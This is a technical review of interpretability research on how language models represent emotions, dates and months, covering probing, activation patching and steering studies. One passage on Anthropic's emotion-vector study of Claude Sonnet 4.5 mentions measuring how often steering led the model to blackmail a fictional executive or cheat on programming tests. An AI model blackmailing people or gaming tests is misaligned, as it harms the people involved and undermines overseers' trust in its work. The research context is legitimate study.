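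In every model, probes transferred better from vignettes to keyword texts than in the other direction. Keeman concludes that probes trained on vignettes capture a purer emotion signal. But keyword texts are easier to classify, so any probe scores higher on them. A fairer comparison measures each transferred probe against a probe trained on the kind of text used for the test. In Llama-8B instruct, the keyword probe falls short by 0.056 on the vignettes (0.981 − 0.925) and the vignette probe by 0.050 on the keyword texts (1.000 − 0.950). This reduces the difference between the two directions from 0.025 to 0.006. In the other 8B and 9B models, the difference shrinks to between 0.004 and 0.022. In the 1B models it is still 0.05–0.06, so there is some support for a purer signal in those models, but little in the larger ones.

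Keeman also measured how the activations cluster, using silhouette scores, which compare each text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group and range from −1 to 1. In four of the six models (all but Llama-8B instruct and Gemma-9B base), activations clustered more by type of text than by emotion. All the scores were between 0.04 and 0.13, so none of the clusters was distinct. The comparison is also biased against emotion, because there are eight emotion groups and only two types of text, and with more groups another one is more likely to be close by. And since the two types of text differ in length and narrator, clustering by type does not show that the keywords dominate the activations.

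### One mechanism or two?

Keeman infers two separate mechanisms from these results. "Affect reception" detects that something emotional is happening and does not need keywords, while "emotion categorization" identifies the emotion and partly relies on them. The main argument is that removing keywords harms only categorization. However, the keyword texts have no neutral counterparts, and the study gives no emotional-against-neutral score for them, so it lacks a baseline to show that detection was unaffected.

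AUROC flattens near the top, so the score could also stay perfect despite a moderate loss of separation, such as a fall in Cohen's d from eight to five. These scores therefore can't be used to rank the six models by how well they detect emotion, and Cohen's d would be more useful.

Naming which of eight emotions a text expresses is also harder than detecting that it expresses one. The eight-way AUROCs on the vignettes correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 2.1 to 3.2. Suppose a single representation places emotional texts five standard deviations from neutral ones, and each emotion 2.1 from the others. The AUROC would be 1.000 for detection and 0.93 for naming, as in Llama-1B instruct, so the difference does not require a second mechanism. Similarly, imprecise map coordinates can separate European cities from Australian ones perfectly and still confuse Brussels with Amsterdam.

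The easier task would reach its ceiling in an earlier layer even if a single representation gradually became sharper, so the difference in depth does not show that there is more than one representation either. The lower eight-way score may come partly from ambiguous texts rather than missing keywords, since no panel of readers checked that the vignettes convey the intended emotions. A text that contains "furious" leaves little doubt about its label, but a man who discovers that his brother has robbed him might feel rage, grief or disgust.

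In the follow-up, Keeman tested a larger set of vignettes with an emotion classifier trained on Reddit comments. The classifier rated them as more emotional than their neutral counterparts (0.44 versus 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it identified the intended emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for texts with keywords. Keeman sees this as the same split between detecting an emotion and naming it. But guessing among the classifier's seven labels would be right 14.3% of the time, so the lower score points to a systematic error, and the classifier assigned most of its probability to disgust. The probes on Llama and Gemma did far better on the original vignettes, so the difficulty comes at least partly from the classifier.

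Keeman also disabled individual layers. Setting the attention output of layer 9 to zero in Llama-1B instruct reduced accuracy by 52.5% on the keyword texts and 91.7% on the vignettes. In Gemma-9B instruct, disabling any single layer reduced accuracy by at most 20% on either set. The 1B model may process the vignettes differently, or it may have been less certain of its answers on them, so that a small disturbance could change them. Comparing keyword texts and vignettes on which the model was equally confident would help distinguish these explanations.

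*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) offers a different account of what the probes find in the early and middle layers. The study used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In two Gemma models and one Llama model, features for syntax appeared first, then features for concepts and situations, and finally features for emotions. Shu and colleagues suggest that Tak's probes probably succeed in the middle layers because they detect concepts that accompany emotions. The same could be true of Keeman's early detection of emotional texts. This account is only suggestive, because it relies on automatic descriptions of the features, which a language model sorted into syntax, concept and emotion.

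Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, lists ongoing work which finds that detection and categorization lie along perpendicular directions. By itself, that would be weak evidence for two mechanisms, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular (the typical cosine is about 1/64) and a single representation can vary along many perpendicular axes. A better test would be to look for one ablation that impairs detection but not categorization among emotional texts, and another that does the reverse.

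### Patching rage into grief

Keeman regards activation patching as the causal evidence for two mechanisms. Patching between keyword texts succeeded in 75–87.5% of attempts at the best layer, and patching between vignettes in 44.6–62.5%. The most important test was copying activations from keyword texts into runs on vignettes. In the three models for which the paper gives figures, this succeeded for seven of eight pairs when both texts had the same emotion, and for all 17 pairs when the emotions differed, for example when activations from a rage text were copied into a run on a grief vignette.

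Keeman defines success as a shift towards the source text's emotion. When activations from a rage text are patched into a grief vignette, success therefore means that the model shifts towards "rage". A 100% success rate suggests that the patch carries the specific emotion, which is close to what Tak and colleagues found. Keeman concludes the opposite, that the patch carries only a general signal that the text is emotional, which then helps the model to identify the vignette's own emotion. That conclusion requires "success" to mean that the model answers "grief".

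| What the patch might carry | Answer after copying rage into a grief vignette | A useful control |
|---|---|---|
| A general signal that the text is emotional | Grief, more often than before | Patch from a neutral text, which should not help |
| The emotion of the source | Rage | Patch rage into a neutral text, which should also give rage |
| Nothing relevant, because the model already answered correctly | Grief, as before | Record the answer without any patch |

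The paper's definition favours the second row. That row could also explain why patching between vignettes was less successful, since activations from keyword texts may carry a clearer label. If success instead meant naming the vignette's emotion, the third row would be a serious possibility, especially if Keeman followed Tak's practice of using only texts the model already labels correctly.

The higher success rate for different emotions is not reliable. Each model failed on only one of the 25 pairs, since 87.5% of the eight same-emotion pairs is seven successes. If that failure was equally likely to occur in any pair, it had a 32% chance (8/25) of occurring in a same-emotion pair. Keeman also reports results from the layer with the highest success rate, which makes 100% easier to reach.

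### Training and testing on the same topics

Keeman tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the texts into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. The five parts had about the same mix of emotions, but the paper does not mention keeping whole topics out of training.

This matters because each emotion has only 12 vignettes, so each part contains two or three. For every test vignette, the training set therefore included at least one of the three others with the same emotion and topic, and 2.6 on average. The eight-way probe could score well by matching similar stories, for example by learning that texts about stolen money and a relative belong to rage. With thousands of dimensions and fewer than 80 training vignettes, it could easily learn such combinations. A stricter test would train on two topics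 and test on the third.

*Dive into the Chasm* (2024) compares random splits with splits by topic for probes on other tasks. The gap between the two varied considerably across language models. Holding out topics could therefore change both Keeman's scores and how the six models compare with each other.

Keeman separately tested whether vignettes with the same emotion but different topics had more similar activations than vignettes with different emotions. None of the 48 comparisons (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for the number of tests. The lowest uncorrected p-values, 0.004 and 0.006, were both for grief, in Gemma-9B base and Llama-8B instruct. Keeman estimates that the test had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size seen for most emotions, so the result is inconclusive. The study therefore has not shown that its emotion representations are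 independent of topic.

Keeman concedes that three topics are too few to separate emotion from topic cleanly, and the follow-up set doubles the number to six, with 24 vignettes per emotion. These vignettes would make a test with held-out topics much more informative, but the follow-up only presents the texts, without probing any language model.

### Other words, topic and plot

The probes cannot be relying only on emotion words such as "grief" and "furious", because they also worked on vignettes that contain none.

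The probes also do not seem to detect vivid writing. Keeman tested this in Llama-1B instruct with 24 detailed neutral descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and warehouse logistics. The emotional-against-neutral probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. The 0.999 is inflated because the probe had been trained on those vignettes, but none of the 24 new texts scored above 0.34. However, Keeman deliberately left out human stakes, personal relationships, urgency and danger, so a probe that detected only whether something important was happening to a person would have given the same low scores.

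According to Keeman, scores for these vivid texts fell from 0.32 at layer 0 to 0.04 at layer 10 as the model moved from vocabulary to meaning. Layer 0 can't mean the bare embeddings, although the paper suggests it does, because the colon has the same embedding in every prompt and every text would have received the same score. The 0.32 probably comes from the output of the first layer, where attention has already brought in information from the other words. The fall still shows that later layers separate these texts better, but it doesn't show that they do so by representing emotion.

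The vignettes also contain words that suggest an emotion without naming it. An urn beside a photograph, for example, strongly suggests a death. In the follow-up, Keeman checked the vignettes and neutral texts with VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list. The vignettes had about three times the negative score of the neutral texts, partly because of words such as "death" and "died". But VADER's scores did not track the intended emotions. They were in the wrong direction in six of the eight categories, so counting positive and negative words would not identify those emotions.

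In the follow-up's example of a matched pair, more than the emotion changes. In the rage version, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and there are six automatic deposits. The two texts have almost the same length, characters and objects, but the words "zero" and "withdrawal" could still separate them. Fixed word lists cannot show how well a classifier trained on these texts could use such words to tell the versions apart. Training a classifier on word counts alone, and testing it on topics left out of training, would measure this.

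Plot is hard to remove from a text without emotion words, because events have to convey the emotion. Researchers could vary the emotion while keeping the main event the same. For example, one text could describe a widow grieving for her husband, and another a widow relieved that her husband's long illness is over. Both could sit at the same table, with the same urn and cold coffee.

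## Time as a quantity and as a cycle

The studies so far treat fear and grief as present in a text or absent, so two groups of texts are enough to define a gap. To show that activations encode dates, however, researchers have to predict the date itself from them. Comparing people who died before 1500 with people who died later would produce a large gap even if the model had only a crude feature for "old".

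In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name, title or headline through the base models of Meta's Llama 2 family and recorded the residual stream at its last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the date from these activations. The result is still a direction, but a text's score along it is now a predicted date.

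The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true date, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average date. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The table gives R² on held-out items, 60% of the way through each model, with the scores of a nonlinear probe (256 hidden units) in brackets.

| Model | People, year of death | Works, release date | Headlines, publication date |
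|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 (0.775) | 0.788 (0.746) | 0.564 (0.467) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 (0.818) | 0.806 (0.808) | 0.645 (0.656) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 (0.839) | 0.885 (0.884) | 0.746 (0.739) |

Probes predict dates more accurately from larger models' activations, especially for headlines. The nonlinear probe scores at most 0.014 higher than the linear one, and up to 0.097 lower on the smallest model, so the linear probe recovers nearly all the date information that either probe can. R² rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Asking the model for the date in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

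### Leaving out a century

A probe can predict dates with a high R² even if the model has no timeline. The model might have a separate, unrelated feature for each century, and a regression trained on the true dates could assign the right date to each feature. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a whole century of people, a decade of works, or a year of headlines left out. They scored these probes by proximity error, the share of other items whose predictions are closer to an item's true date than its own prediction is. Random predictions would give an error of about 0.5.

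In the 70B model, leaving out the block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for people, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The activations for neighbouring periods must therefore resemble each other, which unrelated features for each century would not explain. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that overlapping features for periods of different lengths could explain it. Most of the left-out blocks also had training data on both sides, so the probe mainly had to interpolate between dates it was trained on.

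Transfer between kinds of works was weaker. Leaving out one kind, such as books, raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271. The ranking within the left-out kind stayed good, so a constant shift in the predicted dates probably accounted for much of the error.

### The neurons said to track time

The same study looked for single neurons (units in the feed-forward layers) whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. The activity of one such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B, correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of works. Gurnee and Tegmark held this neuron's activity at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". They tried a song, a film and a book, and the predicted decade changed for all three.

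They also set the neuron to zero and listed the ten places in Wikipedia text where the model's predictions worsened most. Only two were digits of a year. Most of the others were titles of albums and songs, as in "the band's third studio album". Information about the year may help a model predict the title, but the neuron could also respond to pop-music releases in general, and three prompts are too few to settle this.

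### Dates from the company of words

The main objection is that dates can be read off which words occur together. Writers describe medieval people with medieval vocabulary, so a name's associations could reveal its period without any timeline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same regression to Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. (He ran similar tests on emotions.)

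| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Year of death, R² | Correlation within centuries | Expected from a noisy timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Word vectors reach more than half of Llama's R² without a network processing the name. The clues they contain can be indirect. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

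Averaged word vectors don't identify which person a name refers to, so Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, one per person or place. For people with such a vector, these reached an R² of 0.80 for year of death, against 0.82 for Llama 2 7B. For places, they reached 0.79 on both coordinates, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama. The comparison favors the article vectors, because each is already matched to the right person or place and comes from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data. Still, it shows that fixed associations can carry nearly as much information about dates as a 7B model's activations.

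Barenholtz also argues that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting. A predictor that knows only the century of each death reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and within centuries the models' predictions barely correlate with the true dates. But a real timeline with errors of this size would look the same. Only 0.4% of the variance in death years lies within centuries. If predictions follow one timeline with random error of equal size at all dates, the correlation within centuries should be about

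r = √(0.004R² / (0.004R² + 1 − R²)).

The last column of the table gives these values, which match the measured ones almost exactly for both word vectors and language models. The low correlations are therefore not evidence against a timeline, but they also don't suggest that language models have a special one, because averaged word vectors fit the same pattern.

Leaving out longer periods separates the language models from the word vectors more clearly. Barenholtz divided the people into five equal groups by year of death and predicted the years in each group with a probe trained on the other four. R² fell to −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the article vectors, but stayed positive for Pythia (0.11) and Llama (0.19). For deaths between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama and 183 for GloVe. For the earliest group, where the probe had to extrapolate, Llama's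 median error was 509 years. The language models contain some information about dates that the word vectors lack, but an R² of 0.19 is far too low for a usable timeline.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) complicate the objection in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* by explaining why the word vectors succeed. How often two years appear together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors trained on such statistics arrange the years along a smooth curve. Each coordinate of the curve is a wave in time, and the slowest waves are the largest. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight line, much as a Fourier series does. The vectors in large language models have a similar shape. If this is right, word associations already contain a timeline, so the two are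 not rival explanations.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports general features for years in layers 4 to 7 of a language model, alongside features for the names of contemporary public figures and the language of the coronavirus pandemic.

### Changing the year inside the model

A model whose activations reveal a date need not compute with it, so several studies changed the activations and observed the output.

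Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for activation directions that predict the birth year a model gives when asked, whether or not it is correct. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space predicted this year with an R² of 0.91, while controls with shuffled labels found no predictive directions. They then added multiples of single directions to the activations. Llama normally answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Adding multiples of the strongest direction moved the answer to 1941 at one extreme and 1815 at the other, though some intermediate strengths gave 1619. The direction therefore affects which year the model states, but this experiment only tests recall.

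To choose a verb tense, a model must also relate the year to the present. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used prompts such as "In 1960 there", which should continue with "was", and prompts with later years, which should continue with "is" or "will". They searched OLMo2-7B for a single direction along which swapping the activations of two prompts would also swap the tense, and found one at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. The same search failed in a network with random weights, and randomly chosen directions in the trained model did not swap the tense.

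The direction may represent something less specific than time. Swapping in activations from four-digit numbers that were not dates also produced the expected tense more than 90% of the time in early layers. A model could thus use a simple comparison between the size of a number and a threshold near the current year to produce the expected tense.

The model also doesn't seem to have one representation of "now". When van Adrichem and colleagues specified a different current year in the system prompt, instruct models named that year in 94.6% of cases, but the year at which their verbs changed tense moved to it in only 1.7%.

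None of these interventions has a model compare two historical dates or calculate the years between them. Intervening along a date probe's direction during such a task would be a stronger test of whether the model uses a timeline.

The order of events within a text is a separate matter because it need not involve calendar dates. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) projects the representations of successive text segments onto one direction and checks whether the scores follow the order of the segments. It finds a good deal of order information in the values that attention heads store as the model processes the text.

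### Twelve months on a circle

Months have an order too, but it repeats, with January following December. Suppose a model represents the twelve months as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The last column shows the result of fitting a linear regression from the two coordinates to the month's number.

| Month | Coordinates | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| January (1) | (1, 0) | 5.5 |
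| February (2) | (0.87, 0.5) | 3.8 |
| March (3) | (0.5, 0.87) | 2.8 |
| April (4) | (0, 1) | 2.8 |
| May (5) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 3.8 |
| June (6) | (−0.87, 0.5) | 5.5 |
| July (7) | (−1, 0) | 7.5 |
| August (8) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 9.2 |
| September (9) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 10.2 |
| October (10) | (0, −1) | 10.2 |
| November (11) | (0.5, −0.87) | 9.2 |
| December (12) | (0.87, −0.5) | 7.5 |

Comparing January with July gives a gap of 2, the largest possible on this circle. Comparing the odd-numbered months with the even-numbered ones gives a gap of zero, because both groups average (0, 0), even though every month has its own place on the circle. A trained linear probe would also fail, because odd and even months alternate around the circle and no straight line separates them. A zero gap can therefore mean that the researcher divided the texts badly.

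No single direction puts all twelve months in calendar order. On a direction at angle φ, a month at angle θ scores cos(θ − φ), which rises around half of the circle and falls around the other half. January to December covers 330 degrees, so the scores can't rise or fall the whole way. On the direction that best separates January from July, April and October both score zero. The regression still has a respectable-looking R² of 0.63, even though it puts January after April.

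A probe can instead predict two numbers for each month, the cosine and sine of its angle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call this a circular probe. They first found the circles without such a probe, by grouping similar features from sparse autoencoders. Days and months appeared in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

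These circles may also come from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues show that word vectors for the months will form a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The circle remained when they removed all direct co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more with December than with August. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

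### What models do with the circles

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as what month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 answered only 10 correctly even though its activations arrange the months in a circle, so such a circle is evidently not enough for calendar arithmetic.

To test whether the better models use their circles of days and months, the group moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day or month. The circle therefore carries the information about where to start counting.

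Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B counts months by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied it from the month question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They could reliably recover the circle for the answer only from layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared at layer 18.

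The two findings are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed which month the model starts from, and Feucht and colleagues traced what it does next. The intervention shows that the model reads the month from the circle, but it doesn't show that the model does arithmetic on the circle.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

On a circle drawn through the seven days of the week, the points between days may correspond to times of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

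Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. They then steered the model as it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next or previous day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the same distance along the direction that separates "early" from "late", which lies outside the plane, changed it by one to two hours.

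Gupta and colleagues also found that small changes to an activation affect later layers least when the activation is near one of the seven days and more when it is between days, as if the model had seven separate states. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along it. They caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations a model normally produces. There are also only seven days of the week, so they are more likely than most concepts to form separate states. Colour, which varies continuously, would be a harder test, which the group leaves to future work.

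## 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the Anthropic study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed an emotion vector (a difference-of-means direction) for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added some of these vectors to the model's activations and measured how often it blackmailed a fictional executive or cheated on programming tests. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers can repeat the work only on other models.

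### From stories to vectors

The 171 emotions include "afraid" and "worthless". For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a student whose scholarship application fails, for a total of 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the stories did this.

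The team ran every story through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let μₑ be the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion e, and μ̄ the average of μₑ over all 171 emotions. The first version of the vector is

dₑ = μₑ − μ̄.

A second step removes some confounds. Claude also wrote neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an AI for help with matters such as code or facts and neither side shows any feeling. The team calculated the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. They took the top components, u₁ to uₖ, that together account for 50% of the variance, and subtracted each vector's part along them:

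vₑ = dₑ − Σᵢ (uᵢ·dₑ) uᵢ.

This clean-up made scores fluctuate less from token to token, but the main findings also held without it. Most of the results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Every emotion appears with every topic, so a topic such as the neighbour's fence contributes to all 171 averages and largely cancels out. Topic is therefore less of a worry here than in Keeman's vignettes. But the plot can still change with the emotion. In the paper's printed "desperate" stories, people lose jobs, bounce rent cheques and take belongings to a pawn shop. The stories also rely on stock body language. In four of the five "surprised" stories, someone's jaw drops or mouth opens. The clean-up probably doesn't remove these features, because they hardly vary across neutral dialogues about code.

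### Other emotions as the baseline

Keeman compared emotional texts with neutral ones, and the GPT-2 experiment compared fear with calm. Sofroniew and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of all 171, which changes what a vector measures. Suppose a model had two numbers for each text, how emotional it is and how pleasant it is, and neutral texts were at (0, 0).

| Emotion | Average activation | Minus neutral | Minus the average emotion |
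|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | (10, −4) | (10, −4) | (0, −3) |
| Grief | (10, −5) | (10, −5) | (0, −4) |
| Joy | (10, 6) | (10, 6) | (0, 7) |

With the neutral baseline, the vectors for fear and joy have a cosine similarity of 0.61 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Both mostly indicate that a text is emotional. Subtracting the average emotion, (10, −1), removes this shared part and leaves two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions. In Keeman's terms, a neutral baseline is suited to detecting whether a text is emotional, and an average over emotions to identifying which emotion it expresses.

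Using the average as the baseline also makes it less likely that a "fear" vector merely responds to intensity or unpleasantness, because the average includes anger, disgust and grief. It doesn't remove unpleasantness entirely, because it also includes pleasant emotions such as joy and calm.

The disadvantage is that the zero point depends on the list of emotions. The study groups the 171 emotions into ten clusters, and 116 of the emotions are in mostly unpleasant clusters, such as "Hostile Anger" and "Despair and Shame". A text without emotion could therefore score as mildly pleasant. The 171 vectors also sum to zero, so each must point partly away from some of the others. Some opposing pairs therefore had to exist, though it is still informative that joy and sadness are one of them.

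### What the vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues first ran the vectors over large collections of documents and chat logs. The passages that scored highest on each vector illustrated the corresponding emotion, so the vectors are not specific to Claude's stories or to the 100 topics. But because these are only the top-scoring passages, they do not show how often a vector scores high on text without the emotion, or low on text with it.

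The team then passed each vector directly through the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token, to see which next words the vector makes more likely. For the "desperate" vector, the top-scoring word is "desperate", followed by words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The prompt had banned "desperate" from the stories, so the vector reflects more than the stories' vocabulary. The match is looser for "calm", whose top five tokens include "relax" but also "thought" and "amusing".

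A vector might also encode plot details from the stories. To test this, the researchers steered the model with 12 of the vectors and asked it "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation. The model did not recount events from the stories, and generally replied that it had no context. When it continued the words "He feels", steering with each vector made that vector's emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely.

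Twelve further prompts each describe a situation, such as a child's first steps, the death of a dog or an eviction notice, without naming the target emotion. The vector for the intended emotion generally scored high at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The wording still contains hints, since one user wakes up "grateful" every morning and another wants to scream. All 12 prompts also raised the "loving" vector, probably because Claude was about to reply sympathetically.

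The most convincing check changes only a number. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). In a related prompt, the user feels great and asks for more Tylenol. The "terrified" score was higher after 8,000 mg than after 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence. Neither vocabulary nor the user's mood, which is cheerful in both versions, can explain the difference. But a vector for danger would give the same result as a vector for fear, because a larger dose is also more dangerous.

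### Valence, arousal and word statistics

Similar emotions have similar vectors, as with fear and anxiety, joy and excitement, and sadness and grief. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the principal components of the 171 vectors to find the main axes along which they vary. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence across the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study. The second accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with arousal, although at some layers arousal is spread over the second and third components. More than half of the variance lies outside the first two components.

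The clusters are mostly sensible, with some odd neighbours. "Amazed" and "disgusted" share a cluster with "terrified", and "vengeful" shares one with "proud".

The team found this map unsurprising and treated it as a sanity check, since they expected that a simple text-embedding model, or even vectors for the emotion words themselves, might give a similar one. That caution fits the findings on dates and months, where statistics about which words occur together were enough to place dates on a timeline and months in a circle. A map of emotions is evidence that the vectors have sensible content, but not that the model uses them.

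The second axis, arousal, also seems to depend on the texts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered valence in two open models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. For arousal, the correlations were at most 0.21 when one of the models wrote the stories and at least 0.43 when the other did. This is a good reason for the requirement in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) that each axis stay stable across layers and across lists of different lengths.

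### Whose emotion, and for how long?

An "afraid" score during a conversation could refer to the user, to the Assistant (the character that Claude plays) or to someone they are discussing. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a good reply. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they mean nothing. The scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with the scores at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). The average scores over the first 20 tokens of the reply correlated much more strongly with the scores at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

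The vectors therefore seem to reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. When one sentence introduces a calm person and someone with a different emotion, and a later sentence refers back to the calm person, the score for "calm" rises again in the later layers. When Claude writes a story, the scores follow the characters' emotions.

The team looked for an emotion representation used only for the Assistant by generating dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotion. Both sets were much the same for the human and the Assistant, and for dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". Steering Claude with the direction for fear in the other speaker led it to offer reassurance.

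A lasting emotional state might still exist along directions that these averages don't capture. The team therefore trained a logistic probe to recognise a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker showed it. The training texts covered five kinds of scenario, each with an introduction describing how the speaker felt. There were 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

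| Scenario | Accuracy on held-out texts (%) |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses the emotion | 71.3 |
| The speaker hides it behind another emotion | 76.0 |
| The speaker talks about a neutral topic | 38.6 |
| The speaker writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0 |
| The speaker discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6 |

These scores are weaker evidence for a lasting emotional state than they appear, because the probe probably overfitted to peculiarities of the generated texts. The researchers drew this conclusion after running it over ordinary documents, where its scores were very low and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The held-out texts came from the same prompts as the training texts, so they shared those peculiarities. The introductions also state the speaker's emotion. If the model read them along with the dialogues, the probe may have learned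 to recover a word from earlier in the text, which would explain why hiding the emotion did not lower the accuracy.

The negative result does not rule out a lasting state in some other form. The model could use attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant, without representing it at every token.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude with its base model, using the same vectors for both. Further training raised the scores for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" just before the reply, and lowered those for "spiteful", "playful" and "exuberant". The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90), so training may have shifted the Assistant's general tone. The comparison assumes that a vector computed in the trained model represents the same concept in the base model.

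### Preferences among 64 activities

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the team listed 64 activities, from collaborating with a human to planning a terrorist attack. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They then used the probabilities of the two answers to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

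They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' scores on the words describing the activity. "Blissful" scores correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and "hostile" scores at −0.74. Much of the correlation for "blissful" comes from the contrast between harmful and harmless activities. Across the 48 activities outside the "misaligned" and "unsafe" categories, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is only about 0.49. Claude's favourite activity, admitting uncertainty, had a "blissful" score of 0.004, lower than the 0.023 for working on something boring.

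To test causation, the team steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering strength is measured as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at that layer. At a strength of 0.5, "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that started level with another would win about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's scores and the ratings predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

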